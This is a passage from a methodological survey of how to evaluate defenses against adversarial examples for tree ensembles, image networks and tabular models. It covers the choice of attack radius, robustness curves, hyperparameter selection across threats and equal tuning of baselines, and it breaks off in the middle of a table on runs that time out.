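The largest radius is about 400 times the smallest. A single radius of 0.05 for all datasets would suit the wine data but would be 15 times too large for the census data and more than 300 times too large for the fraud data.

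Gerlach and colleagues also varied the size of the forest, from 5 to 125 trees and from 3 to 9 levels of splits. On the census, credit and fraud data, deeper trees led to smaller radii, so conventionally trained deep trees seem easier to attack. The small ionosphere dataset showed no clear pattern. The number of trees had little effect once there were enough of them, but the solver's running time grew steeply with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made the search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. Researchers can therefore save computation by searching with fewer trees, but should keep them about as deep as in the final model.

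The search has two weaknesses. The first is that it uses test examples, so information about the test set leaks into the choice of radius. The leak is probably small, because it affects only one number per dataset and all defenses are tested at the same radius. On small datasets, though, the radius depends on a few particular examples. The wine data have about 36 test examples, of which the forest classifies 35 correctly, so the third or fourth easiest example to attack determines the radius. Running the search on validation examples avoids the leak without extra work.

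The second weakness is that the search fixes the reference model's score. If the forest from the search also appears in the results, it will have lost about 10% of its accuracy on every dataset, so its robust accuracy isn't evidence of how vulnerable forests are. Gerlach and colleagues retrained their forests, so the losses in the table could differ from 10%, and they differed by a lot. On the fraud data, the new forest lost 87% of its accuracy, possibly because accuracy falls so steeply near that radius that a small difference between two forests has a large effect.

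A 10% target also leaves little room for defenses to improve accuracy under attack. On the wine data, a perfect defense with the forest's clean accuracy could prevent only three or four test errors. On the census data, six of the eight methods produced results, and five of those six scored 84% or 85% under attack. The census results therefore barely distinguish most of the methods, which is the problem the search was meant to prevent.

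A higher target, such as a 50% loss, would leave more room for differences between defenses to show. Using several targets would be better still, much as the three-radius rule uses several radii. On the malware and fraud data, the best method had the same accuracy with and without an attack, as would a model that always predicts the same class. Reporting the majority-class share beside each result would let readers check for this.

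The same approach works for neural networks. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 42 pretrained image models and tried ℓ∞ radii from 0.25/255 to 1/255. They chose 0.375/255, about a tenth of the usual ImageNet radius, because larger values pushed too many models' accuracy toward zero. Even so, two models were so close to zero under a stronger attack that the researchers left them out of some analyses.

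### Curves over many radii

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing the single radius with a curve that shows robustness at every radius. Few researchers did so at first. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported only one radius.

The choice of radius can reverse a ranking. Risse and colleagues tested four small CIFAR-10 networks with robust training, and the table gives their robust accuracies in the ℓ∞ norm.

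| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a radius of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that two classifiers' curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of radii with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every radius on the first list and the other is better at every radius on the second. Their construction leaves a wide gap between the classes and places the two classifiers' boundaries at opposite ends of it. Each classifier is then vulnerable only on the class next to its boundary, so the distances that determine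 the two curves can be set independently.

However, each of these curves shows a single model. Under per-threat selection, a defense can use a different configuration at each radius, so some crossings may disappear. Teymourian and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the order of defenses changes with the radius, because they retrained models with four fast adversarial training methods for each of four radii. At 4/255, three methods were within half a point of each other, with MultiGrad second at 66.5%. At 16/255, MultiGrad scored zero, while N-FGSM led with 29.2%.

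Defenses change order less often near the usual radii. *Adversarial Frontiers* ranked defenses at ten radii and found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞. But it found only one ℓ∞ pair that changed order beyond the standard radius. Dong, Fu and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* that TRADES beat adversarial training with PGD on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15, which is about 38/255 and far above the usual 8/255.

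Even when one defense leads at every radius, the choice of radius affects how large its advantage looks. In *MAPE* (2026), the proposed defense was 3.1% more effective than another defense at 4/255 and 105.9% more effective at 24/255.

A curve can also show that a defense was fitted too closely to one radius. Risse and colleagues saw the curves of two models bend at about the radius used in training, which suggests that training had moved the decision boundary just past that distance. Testing such a model only at that radius would make it look more robust than it is.

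Reducing the curve to one number also causes problems. *Adversarial Frontiers* divides the area under a defense's curve by the area under the best curve achieved by the whole pool. The area under a curve equals the average perturbation needed to fool the model, counting zero for examples it already gets wrong. Suppose an attacker needs a perturbation of 0.05 to fool defense A on each of ten examples, while defense B fails at 0.01 on eight and at 0.25 on the other two. B has the larger average, 0.058 against 0.05, but at a radius of 0.03 A gets all ten right and B only two. Adding a defense to the pool can also change the score. Curves are therefore most useful alongside the ranks, which can be computed at a few radii chosen in advance.

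### What a real attacker could change

For a particular application, the attacker's limits may determine the radius. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied attacks on classifiers that read marked ballots. Changes up to 8/255 were imperceptible, those at 16/255 began to show, and those at 32/255 were easy to detect. If people inspect the ballots, they would probably notice an attack with a radius much above 16/255.

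In the same study, one network's measured robust accuracy was zero at a radius of 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because every change allowed at a smaller radius is also allowed at a larger one. If measured accuracy rises with the radius, the attack is failing.

Visibility is a poor guide to choosing the radius for tables because people can easily spot a changed value, as He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TabAttackBench*. They also note that features such as income and marital status differ in kind. If a loan dataset covers ages from 18 to 98 and incomes up to $1 million, a radius of 0.1 on scaled features allows a change of eight years or $100,000. If marital status is coded as 0 or 1, the same radius allows a value of 0.1, which no real person could have. He and colleagues therefore also measure how many features an attack changes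 and how unusual the resulting row is.

Separate limits for each feature are more realistic than one radius. Vos and Verwer's method allows them, and the limits can differ for increases and decreases. An applicant might be able to overstate income by 5% but not alter a recorded age. The matching bound still works, since two regions overlap whenever their intervals overlap on every feature. A researcher can vary the attacker's strength by multiplying all the limits by a common factor.

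A realistic radius can still produce a cell in which all defenses tie. This result is useful to someone deploying the model because it means no defense is needed against this attacker. But it adds mostly noise to a general comparison of defenses, where a radius calibrated to the dataset is more informative.

### When to fix the radius

Researchers should fix the radii before they train or attack any of the defenses they compare. Otherwise they could try several radii and keep those at which their own method performs best. They should calculate the radii using only training and validation data, and record the rule, the reference model and the resulting values.

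They should also keep a cell that turns out to be uninformative, because dropping it after seeing the test results would let those results influence which comparisons count. To screen out such cells beforehand, they can write down a minimum accuracy loss, attack the undefended model on validation data, and drop the cells where it loses less than that.

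## Should a defense be tuned for an attack and radius it may not know in advance?

Per-threat selection assumes that the defender knows the attack and the radius. Researchers know both because they fix them before training, but the owner of a deployed model may not. Single-configuration selection instead picks one configuration of each defense per dataset and tests that model under every threat. Both rules choose using only validation data, but they can produce different winners.

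### The case for each rule

To find which method best resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, a fair comparison should tune every method for that threat, because anyone who faced it would do the same. Otherwise a method with a default training radius of 2/255 could lose at 8/255 even if it would have won after training at a larger radius.

Per-threat selection also keeps a defense's score in each cell independent of the other threats in the benchmark. If one configuration must serve all threats, adding a radius of 16/255 can change which configuration is selected, and so change the defense's score at 2/255. Some defenders also know the limits of an attack in advance, as with paper ballots that people inspect.

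The argument for a single configuration is that the defender deploys a model before the attacker picks an attack and a radius, perhaps after probing the model. The defender can't switch to a model trained for that radius, because the defender isn't told an altered input's radius. If a defense is tuned separately for each attack and radius, its scores may therefore describe performance that no single deployed model achieves.

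Per-threat selection also helps some defenses more than others. If *R*(*c*, *t*) is the robust accuracy of configuration *c* under threat *t*, and there are *T* threats, then

$$\max_c \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} R(c,t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max_c R(c,t).$$

The left side is the best average that one configuration can reach, and the right side is the average when a configuration is selected for each threat. The two are equal if one configuration is best for every threat. The gap is large for a defense whose best training radius changes a lot with the threat, and zero for a defense with nothing to tune.

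### Two defenses and four results

Suppose defense A has two configurations, and defense B has one configuration that is its best at both radii. For simplicity, validation and test accuracies are the same.

| Model | Small radius | Large radius | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first configuration | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| A, second configuration | 72 | 50 | 61 |
| B | 77 | 47 | 62 |

Here is what happens under four selection rules:

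| Rule for choosing A's configuration | A's scores | Result against B |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each threat | 80 and 50 | A wins both cells |
| Best mean | 72 and 50 | One cell each; B has the higher mean |
| Best score on its worst threat | 72 and 50 | One cell each; A has the higher minimum |
| Best on the other threat | 72 and 40 | B wins both cells |

Under per-threat selection, A looks better at both radii, but no single model scores both 80 and 50. A curve of these scores over the radius would join points from two different models. In the last row, each radius is treated as a threat the defender did not foresee. A then does badly because each of its configurations is specialized.

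The mean also depends on how much weight each radius gets. If the small radius has weight *w*, A's configurations score 40 + 40*w* and 50 + 22*w*, and B scores 47 + 30*w*. B wins only if *w* is between 0.375 and 0.7. A would win on a benchmark with three small radii and one large one, where *w* = 0.75.

### Transfer attacks and query attacks

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* gives an example in which the best configuration depends on the attack. The paper mostly studies networks with ordinary training, and varies only their learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), momentum and batch size. It considers two types of attack, neither of which requires access to the model's internals. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains substitute models, builds adversarial examples against them, and tries those examples on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target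 and learns from its outputs. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries, and both attacks used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

Lower momentum helped against both transfer and query attacks. Lower learning rates, lower weight decay and larger batches helped against transfer attacks, but the opposite settings tended to help against query attacks. The paper attributes this difference to smoothness, meaning how gently the loss curves as the input changes. Substitute models are usually smooth, so adversarial examples built on them work better against a smooth target. But a less smooth target is easier to fool through queries, because a smaller change to the input is enough.

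The paper then searched 100 configurations for a compromise, scoring each on clean accuracy and on robust accuracy under the worse of the two attacks. The table shows results for single networks on CIFAR-10.

| Configuration | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001, other settings at default | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Learning rate 0.1, other settings at default | 95% | 0% | 26% |
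| Compromise | 87% | 51% | 30% |

The compromise did better than both other configurations under both attacks. It combined a high learning rate of about 0.13, which helps against query attacks, with a low weight decay and a batch size of 1,024, which help against transfer attacks. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from changing one hyperparameter at a time.

The best query accuracy from changing a single hyperparameter was 36%, so the compromise may have lost about 6 points. That difference is hard to trust because the default configuration's query accuracy varied across the paper's four single-hyperparameter experiments (26%, 28%, 29% and 34%), even though each figure is an average of three runs. The attacks ran on 1,000 test images, and the paper describes no separate set for the search, so the compromise's scores may be a little too high.

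Adversarially trained models from earlier work scored about 69% under transfer attacks and 68% under query attacks, well above the compromise on both, so the conflict may be much weaker for defenses than for ordinary training. A researcher can check this for any defense by comparing its per-threat scores with those of its best compromise.

### Selecting on the mean or on the worst threat

Selecting on the mean supports a claim about average performance if the weights match how often each attack occurs. Few defenders know those frequencies, and equal weights assume that all the attacks are equally common.

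Selecting on the worst threat supports a claim about the minimum accuracy a user can expect against any listed threat. If the threats are one attack at several radii, this rule picks the configuration that is best at the largest radius, because true robust accuracy can't rise with the radius. The rule is more useful when the threats are of different types.

A stricter version is union accuracy, the share of examples that a model classifies correctly under every threat. It can be well below the lowest single score, because different attacks break different examples. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that scored 62.2% under an ℓ2 attack and 61.5% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, but had a union accuracy of 55.0%. In *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), the proposed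 defense scored 28.4% on CIFAR-100 under ℓ1 attacks but 18.2% on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The definition is worth checking, because *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ accuracies.

Defenses with similar mean robust accuracy can differ widely in union accuracy. Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against four attacks at once, using either the average loss over the attacks or the largest loss. Training on the average loss gave a mean robust accuracy of 54.5% and a union accuracy of 30.4%, compared with 54.2% and 37.4% for the largest loss. Selecting on the mean would therefore favor the average loss, gaining 0.3 points of mean accuracy but losing 7 points of union accuracy.

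Raw means also give hard threats little influence. If the best possible score is 80% under one attack and 20% under another, losing 10 points costs the same under both, although it is half of what anyone could achieve under the second. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, correct for this with a competitiveness ratio. For a model *h* and threat *t*, it is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of } h \text{ under } t}{\text{best accuracy of any model under } t}.$$

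Nobody knows the true best accuracy, so the benchmark uses the average accuracy of three networks trained directly against that threat. It judges a single fixed model by how close it comes to models trained for each threat separately. In the example above, with 80 and 50 as the best accuracies, B's average ratio is 95.1 and that of A's second configuration is 95.0, so using the ratio almost removes the difference between the defenses. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) also compares defenses by their average ratio on this benchmark.

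MultiRobustBench tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The highest average ratio was 67.76, while the highest ratio on a model's worst threat was only 3.30, and the two results came from different models. The three models that did best on their worst threat ranked fourth to sixth on average. As one method trained, its average ratio generally rose while its worst ratio fell, so the choice of when to stop training can also depend on which ratio is used.

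These worst-threat scores are too low to be a good basis for selection. The top three models scored 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, so they all failed almost completely against some attack, and a small change in that attack could reorder them. The worst-threat rule works only at radii where some configurations do reasonably well.

### Held-out threats and the DomainBed parallel

A defense may also face attacks that nobody listed. To test this, researchers can select a configuration using some threats and run the final test with others. Dai and colleagues formalize this with a knowledge set, the attacks that a defender may use to train and select a model. The defender has full knowledge if this set matches the test attacks, partial knowledge if it contains only some of them, and no knowledge if the two sets don't overlap.

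Research on domain generalization faced a similar problem earlier. It studies models that must work on a kind of data missing from their training, such as cartoons after training on photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced a test suite called DomainBed and compared three ways of choosing among 20 random configurations:

- Use validation examples from the training domains.
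- Leave out each training domain in turn, and choose the configuration that does best on average on the domains left out.
- Use validation examples from the test domain, which they call oracle selection.

They report oracle results separately and do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, because it requires data the user would not have. They also limit oracle selection to one evaluation on the test domain per configuration, so that domain cannot be used to choose when to stop training.

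The choice of rule changed whether ordinary training on all the domains together beat invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. Ordinary training led by 67.0% to 66.0% when the researchers selected on the training domains, but IRM led by 69.2% to 68.9% under oracle selection.

Almost all of this reversal came from one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, where color relates to the label differently in each domain. Oracle selection raised IRM's accuracy there from 51.8% to 70.2%, but ordinary training's only from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, ordinary training still led IRM by an average of 1.8 points under oracle selection.

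*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) objects to oracle selection because it favors algorithms with more hyperparameters and training tricks. The same objection applies to per-threat selection, as the inequality above shows.

The parallel is limited because a defender who knows about an attack can run it on any validation data, whereas a user who has no cartoons can't validate on cartoons. Per-threat selection is therefore oracle selection only when a paper uses the results to claim robustness against unforeseen attacks. Such a paper should label the results as oracle results and separately report how the defense does when tuned without knowledge of the threat.

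Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm specify how to select its hyperparameters. For defenses, this would mean stating how to choose the training radius when the attacker's radius is unknown.

In DomainBed, leaving out one domain at a time did worse than selecting on the training domains, even though it seems like the best preparation for a new domain. For ordinary training, it averaged 63.8%, compared with 67.0% for selecting on the training domains, and most of the gap again came from Colored MNIST. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) selects on the training domains to avoid leakage, but doubts that this is the best guide to performance on new ones. Choosing well for unknown conditions remains an open problem in domain generalization, and probably for defenses too.

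### How far robustness carries over

The selection rule matters because robustness to one attack often doesn't bring robustness to others, as Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in an early study, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and tested them with six unforeseen attacks, including simulated fog and snow. As in MultiRobustBench, they scored each network's robustness to an attack relative to networks trained against that attack.

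For networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, raising the training radius from 4 to 16 increased the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average score against unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. Tuning the radius for the known attack would therefore have made the network worse against the unforeseen ones. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks scored higher on the unforeseen attacks, up to 50.7.

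Dai and colleagues found more extreme cases in 2025. A network trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 70.0% under ℓ2 but 0.8% under StAdv. They also tried adversarial training with a penalty on how much the network's logits change when random noise is added to an image. The table shows its effect on networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Test | No penalty | Noise penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.5% | 78.0% |
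| ℓ∞, the attack used in training | 51.0% | 40.6% |
| ℓ2 | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| StAdv | 6.3% | 42.3% |
| Changes of color | 56.3% | 70.0% |
| Mean of twelve attacks | 48.7% | 51.6% |
| Union of twelve attacks | 1.3% | 8.4% |

A researcher who selects on the ℓ∞ attack would leave the penalty out, while one who selects on the mean or the union would include it. But selecting on all twelve attacks makes them known threats, so a claim about unforeseen attacks would have to be tested on new ones. Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six test attacks, and the same caution should apply to hyperparameter selection.

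The held-out attacks also have to differ enough from the known ones. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether borrowers would repay a loan. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random repaid loan above a random defaulted one. A neural network trained against the fast gradient sign method had an AUC of 0.952 under that attack and 0.954 under PGD, so holding out PGD would have revealed almost nothing new. When some values were randomly changed to their minimum or maximum, the network's AUC was 0.852, about the same as the 0.855 of a network with no adversarial training.

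This network's AUC on unaltered data was only 0.897, so it apparently did better under attack than without one. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attacks shift a few features by a fixed amount and the trained model learns to recognize the shift. A high score against a known attack can therefore come from detecting traces of that attack, which is another reason to include held-out attacks.

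They also trained on a mixture of attacks, and how well this worked depended on the type of model. For a transformer, the mixture came within 0.004 AUC of the best single-attack training under each of the four attacks, and beat it under one. For the neural network, it fell short by up to 0.044. Some defenses may therefore lose almost nothing by using one model against all threats, but a benchmark has to measure this for each defense.

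### Reporting both results

Researchers can often apply both rules, per-threat selection and a single configuration, to the same trained models. If the training radii are absolute values, the validation attacks run for per-threat selection also provide the scores needed to choose the single configuration, so using both rules adds only test attacks. In the earlier comparison with 12 datasets, nine threats and five defenses, the number of test results would rise from 540 to at most 1,080. It would be lower if both rules picked the same model for some combinations of dataset, threat and defense.

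The main table should use per-threat selection if the claim is about known threats. If the claim is about a model that must face several threats, the table should use single-configuration selection, and researchers should state the threats and their weights. As with the radii, they should decide which claim they are making before they see any test results.

The difference between the two averages also measures how much a defense loses when the radius is unknown. In the example with two radii, A averages 65 under per-threat selection and 61 with one configuration, so it loses 4 points. B averages 62 either way.

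## How much tuning should each defense and baseline receive?

Both selection rules pick from a list of configurations, so the result also depends on how long each defense's list is and who drew it up. Suppose an old defense and a new one can each reach 50% robust accuracy on some dataset. The inventor of the new defense tries thirty configurations, and the best scores 50%. For the old defense, the inventor copies the settings published for a different dataset, and it scores 44%. The paper then reports a six-point advance, although the two defenses would score the same if both were tuned well. Selecting on validation data doesn't prevent this, because the old defense had only one configuration to select from.

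Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, found signs of such a gap in a published comparison of four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The original paper had concluded that its own model was best. When Dodge and colleagues tuned all four by random search, that model needed about 20 configurations on average to reach its published accuracy, while the simplest baseline needed two to reach its own. With a larger budget, every model scored well above its published accuracy, and the best model depended on the budget.

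### SORA and its rivals

The fast adversarial training method SORA is a useful case because its inventors considered this problem and published their tuning results. Fast methods build each training example with a single attack step. Their known weakness is catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero during training while accuracy under the one-step attack rises. SORA is designed to avoid this by adjusting the step size to the curvature of the loss.

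Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with eleven other single-step methods. Besides the usual photograph datasets, they used two medical datasets on which earlier work had not tested these methods: PathMNIST, with nine classes of colorectal tissue, and TissueMNIST, with eight classes of kidney cells. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for one type of network, averaged over three seeds. The radius was 8/255, except for TissueMNIST, where it was 3/255.

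| Training method | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGrad | 43.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| GradAlign | 42.5 | 0.8 | 15.5 |
| MultiGrad | 43.3 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| N-FGSM | 44.0 | 1.9 | 48.2 |
| AAER | 44.0 | 1.9 | 48.2 |
| ELLE | 40.6 | 34.6 | 42.7 |
| SORA | 43.8 | 35.5 | 47.1 |
| PGD, two steps | 42.3 | 40.8 | 46.8 |
| PGD, ten steps | 46.2 | 50.7 | 48.6 |

The seven fast methods in the table differ by up to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 but by almost 35 on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues conclude that existing methods often do poorly on datasets nobody had tried them on, and the table supports this for most of the methods.

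The SORA paper kept its method's three hyperparameters the same on every dataset and network but allowed changes to the competing methods' settings. The reason given is that a fast method loses its purpose if it needs many tuning runs. A typical single-step method makes two forward and two backward passes per batch, and ten-step PGD training makes eleven of each, so six runs of the fast method take more computation than one run of PGD training.

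In principle this choice favors the rivals. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning for the winner would not change the conclusion. But this applies only if the rivals were tuned and SORA's settings did not come from the test datasets, and both conditions are doubtful here.

The main results mostly use the rivals' published settings, even on the medical data. The tuned results come from separate searches on PathMNIST, which used ten-step PGD instead of AutoAttack:

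| Method | Configurations tried | Accuracy in the main results | Best accuracy in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 5 | 0.8 | 8.7 |
| ZeroGrad | 5 | 5.7 | 16.4 |
| AAER | 10 | 23.8 | 32.6 |
| N-FGSM | 7 | 18.8 | 37.1 |
| ELLE | 6 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| SORA | 27 | 43.6 | 46.9 |

Trying seven configurations of N-FGSM cuts SORA's lead over it from 24.7 points to 6.5, so about three quarters of the original lead came from N-FGSM's settings. Teymourian and colleagues say that SORA with fixed settings still beats rivals tuned by exhaustive search. That holds for four of the five rivals. The exception is ELLE, whose best result is slightly above SORA's main result, although ELLE takes twice as long to train and uses three times as much memory. Elsewhere they acknowledge that tuned rivals can come close.

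These figures need some caution. N-FGSM's tuned accuracy may be much lower under a stronger attack, as its published settings gave 18.8% under PGD but 1.9% under AutoAttack. The researchers also probably ran the searches on the test images, although PathMNIST comes with 10,004 validation images, because the search results for the published settings match the main results to the last digit for four of the five rivals.

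Two of SORA's three fixed hyperparameters also came from PathMNIST. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SORA almost always used its largest allowed step, so those datasets gave the researchers no guidance on these two. They tried 27 configurations on PathMNIST, which scored between 19.9% and 46.9%, and adopted the one with the second-highest score, 45.6%. Raising just one of its hyperparameters, from 0.02 to 0.05, gave the lowest score. SORA's PathMNIST results therefore can't show how well it does on an unfamiliar dataset without tuning.

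TissueMNIST is a cleaner test because the researchers tuned nothing on it. N-FGSM and AAER beat SORA there on all four network types, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

A fairer design would choose one fixed configuration for each method on the same calibration datasets, then test all the methods on other datasets. The published searches allow a rough version of the first step. Averaged over CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST, SORA's fixed configuration scores 46.1% under PGD, compared with 43.7% for the best single configuration of ELLE and 38.5% for that of N-FGSM. SORA would still lead, so there is fairly good evidence that it works well at one setting, but weaker evidence that it beats rivals tuned for each dataset. Two-step PGD training is also a serious competitor, since it needs only 50% more computation and beat SORA on PathMNIST by at least 3.4 points with every network tested.

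### Four ways to divide the effort

Using published settings for every method takes the least work and shows what a user gets without tuning. But it favors defenses developed on similar data, as well as any new defense just tuned on the datasets in the comparison. It can also make a good method look useless. In the SORA experiments, TRADES at its published weight scored 48.3% on PathMNIST with one network, but with two others it predicted the same class for every image and scored 18.6%.

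The guidelines of COSEAL, a research network on choosing and configuring algorithms, advise researchers to try the same number of configurations for every approach (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025, *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*). If researchers tune their own method heavily, by hand or automatically, they should ideally tune the baseline just as thoroughly.

Trying the same number of configurations for every defense favors defenses with few hyperparameters. Suppose each hyperparameter works well in only a fifth of its range. Thirty random configurations are almost certain to include a good one for a defense with one hyperparameter, but if a defense has three that must all be right together, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.2³)³⁰, or 21%. It also favors defenses that train slowly, since it ignores how long each configuration takes. Dodge and colleagues add that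 researchers already know good ranges for popular methods, and that nobody can measure how much past work went into finding them.

Equal computing time favors fast methods instead. If time is measured by the number of passes, the time needed for 30 configurations of ten-step PGD training would allow 165 configurations of SORA. This rule suits a user with a fixed budget, but the result depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Researchers also have to decide whether to count the time spent on validation attacks. This could determine how many configurations each method gets for robust forests, where checking a model can take far longer than training it.

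The remaining option is to tune each method until it stops improving. This comes closest to comparing the methods at their best, and it favors defenses with many hyperparameters because they get as many trials as they need. It can take a lot of computation, and a longer search is more likely to pick a configuration that was just lucky on the validation data. It also needs a stopping rule written in advance, such as stopping when doubling the number of trials would add less than half a point, because otherwise researchers may stop tuning a rival's method sooner than their own.

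The right rule depends on the claim. Eimer and colleagues warn against setting out to show that "our method is better", because "better" can mean many things, and ask researchers to specify where, how and why a method works. For a general comparison of defenses, trying the same number of configurations for each method is probably the best main rule, as long as the number is large enough for most methods' performance to level off. Each method's trials should include its published configuration, which the search might otherwise miss.

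### Performance as a function of the search budget

Researchers can avoid relying on a single budget by showing the result for every budget up to the one they used. Dodge and colleagues propose plotting the expected best validation result after *m* random trials. If *V* is the validation score of a randomly drawn configuration, all *m* trials score at most *v* with probability P(*V* ≤ *v*)ᵐ. The expected best score is therefore

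$$\mathbb{E}[V^*_m] = \sum_v v\left[P(V\le v)^m - P(V<v)^m\right].$$

A search with *N* trials provides the estimate. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, *v*₁ to *v*_N, and *m* no larger than *N*, it is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V^*_m] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^m\right].$$

This takes no extra training. The estimate tends to be slightly low because the formula treats the *m* trials as draws with replacement, which can pick the same configuration twice.

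Suppose half of defense A's configurations score 48% and half score 50%, while a fifth of defense B's configurations score 55% and the rest score 40%. After m independent random draws from each defense's configurations, the expected best scores, in percent, are 50 − 2 × 0.5ᵐ for A and 55 − 15 × 0.8ᵐ for B.

| Random trials, *m* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
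| Defense B | 43.0 | 45.4 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 53.4 | 55.0 |

A is ahead with up to four trials, and B is ahead with five or more. Even with five trials, B has a 33% chance of missing all its good configurations, so a single five-trial search could easily favor A.

Dodge and colleagues found a similar crossing in a task that rates the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, beat a neural network for budgets up to about 10 trials, and the network did better with larger budgets. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) repeats the warning that researchers with small and large tuning budgets may draw opposite conclusions about the same models.

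In the PathMNIST searches, applying the formula to two defenses, ELLE with six configurations and SORA with 27, gives 42.0% for ELLE and 39.9% for SORA after one trial, 43.0% and 43.5% after two, and 43.7% and 45.2% after five. SORA therefore needs some tuning to beat ELLE, even though its inventors present it as a method that needs little. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose these configurations on grids instead of at random, and results for both methods vary by about two points between seeds.

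The curve depends on the ranges searched, so researchers should publish the ranges too. It also assumes random search, because each trial in an adaptive search depends on earlier results. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges.

### Tuning models that have no defense

Eimer and colleagues recommend always including a simple, well-known baseline. In a comparison of defenses, the obvious choice is an undefended model. It should go through the same hyperparameter search for robust accuracy as the defenses, because depth, learning rate and other ordinary settings can affect robustness even when training involves no attacks.

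Gerlach and colleagues tuned ordinary random forests and boosted trees for clean and robust accuracy, with the same search they used for six robust methods. On the wine data, the ordinary forest reached 86% accuracy under attack. It matched Groot, one of the strongest robust methods overall, and beat three others: a forest trained on noisy data (84%), Robust Boost (83%) and Treant (77%). The ordinary forest trained in 0.08 seconds, compared with 539 seconds for Treant. On the German credit data it beat Groot by a percentage point, and on the census data it came within a percentage point of the best method.

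The fraud data gave the opposite result. Ordinary forests scored 10% and ordinary boosted trees 3%, compared with 76% for Groot and 78% for Robust Boost, so tuning can't always substitute for a defense. Results elsewhere were close partly because the radii were too small for attacks to lower an undefended forest's accuracy much.

Gerlach and colleagues did not include a forest tuned only for clean accuracy, so their comparison doesn't measure how much the tuning helped. Running both versions would separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the defense. If an ordinary model scores 40% when tuned for clean accuracy and 55% when tuned for robust accuracy, and a defense scores 60%, the defense accounts for only 5 of the 20 points gained.

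For research on tuning methods, Eimer and colleagues suggest comparing a new method with random search that has two, four or ten times the resources. The same test would work for defenses. Researchers could try several times as many configurations for the best existing defense as for the new one, and check whether the new one still performs better.

### Runs that fail or run out of time

With a fixed time limit, some methods may not finish. Gerlach and colleagues allowed each method 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and checking robustness. Treant and the forest trained on noisy data did not finish on the three largest datasets, so they left both out of the results there. Vos and Verwer allowed 30 minutes for each training run. Some methods could stop early and return the best tree found so far. Three others, including Treant and Groot, could not, so if one ran out of time, Vos and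 Verwer substituted a dummy classifier that always predicts the same class. They attribute Treant's low scores to these time-outs.

Suppose we run defenses A, B and C on four datasets, and C does not finish on the last two. The last row shows the score of a constant prediction.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| B | 68 | 62 | 72 | 66 |
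| C | 74 | 66 | no result | no result |
| Constant prediction | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |

C's average rank depends on what the researcher does with the gaps:

| Treatment of the missing results | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
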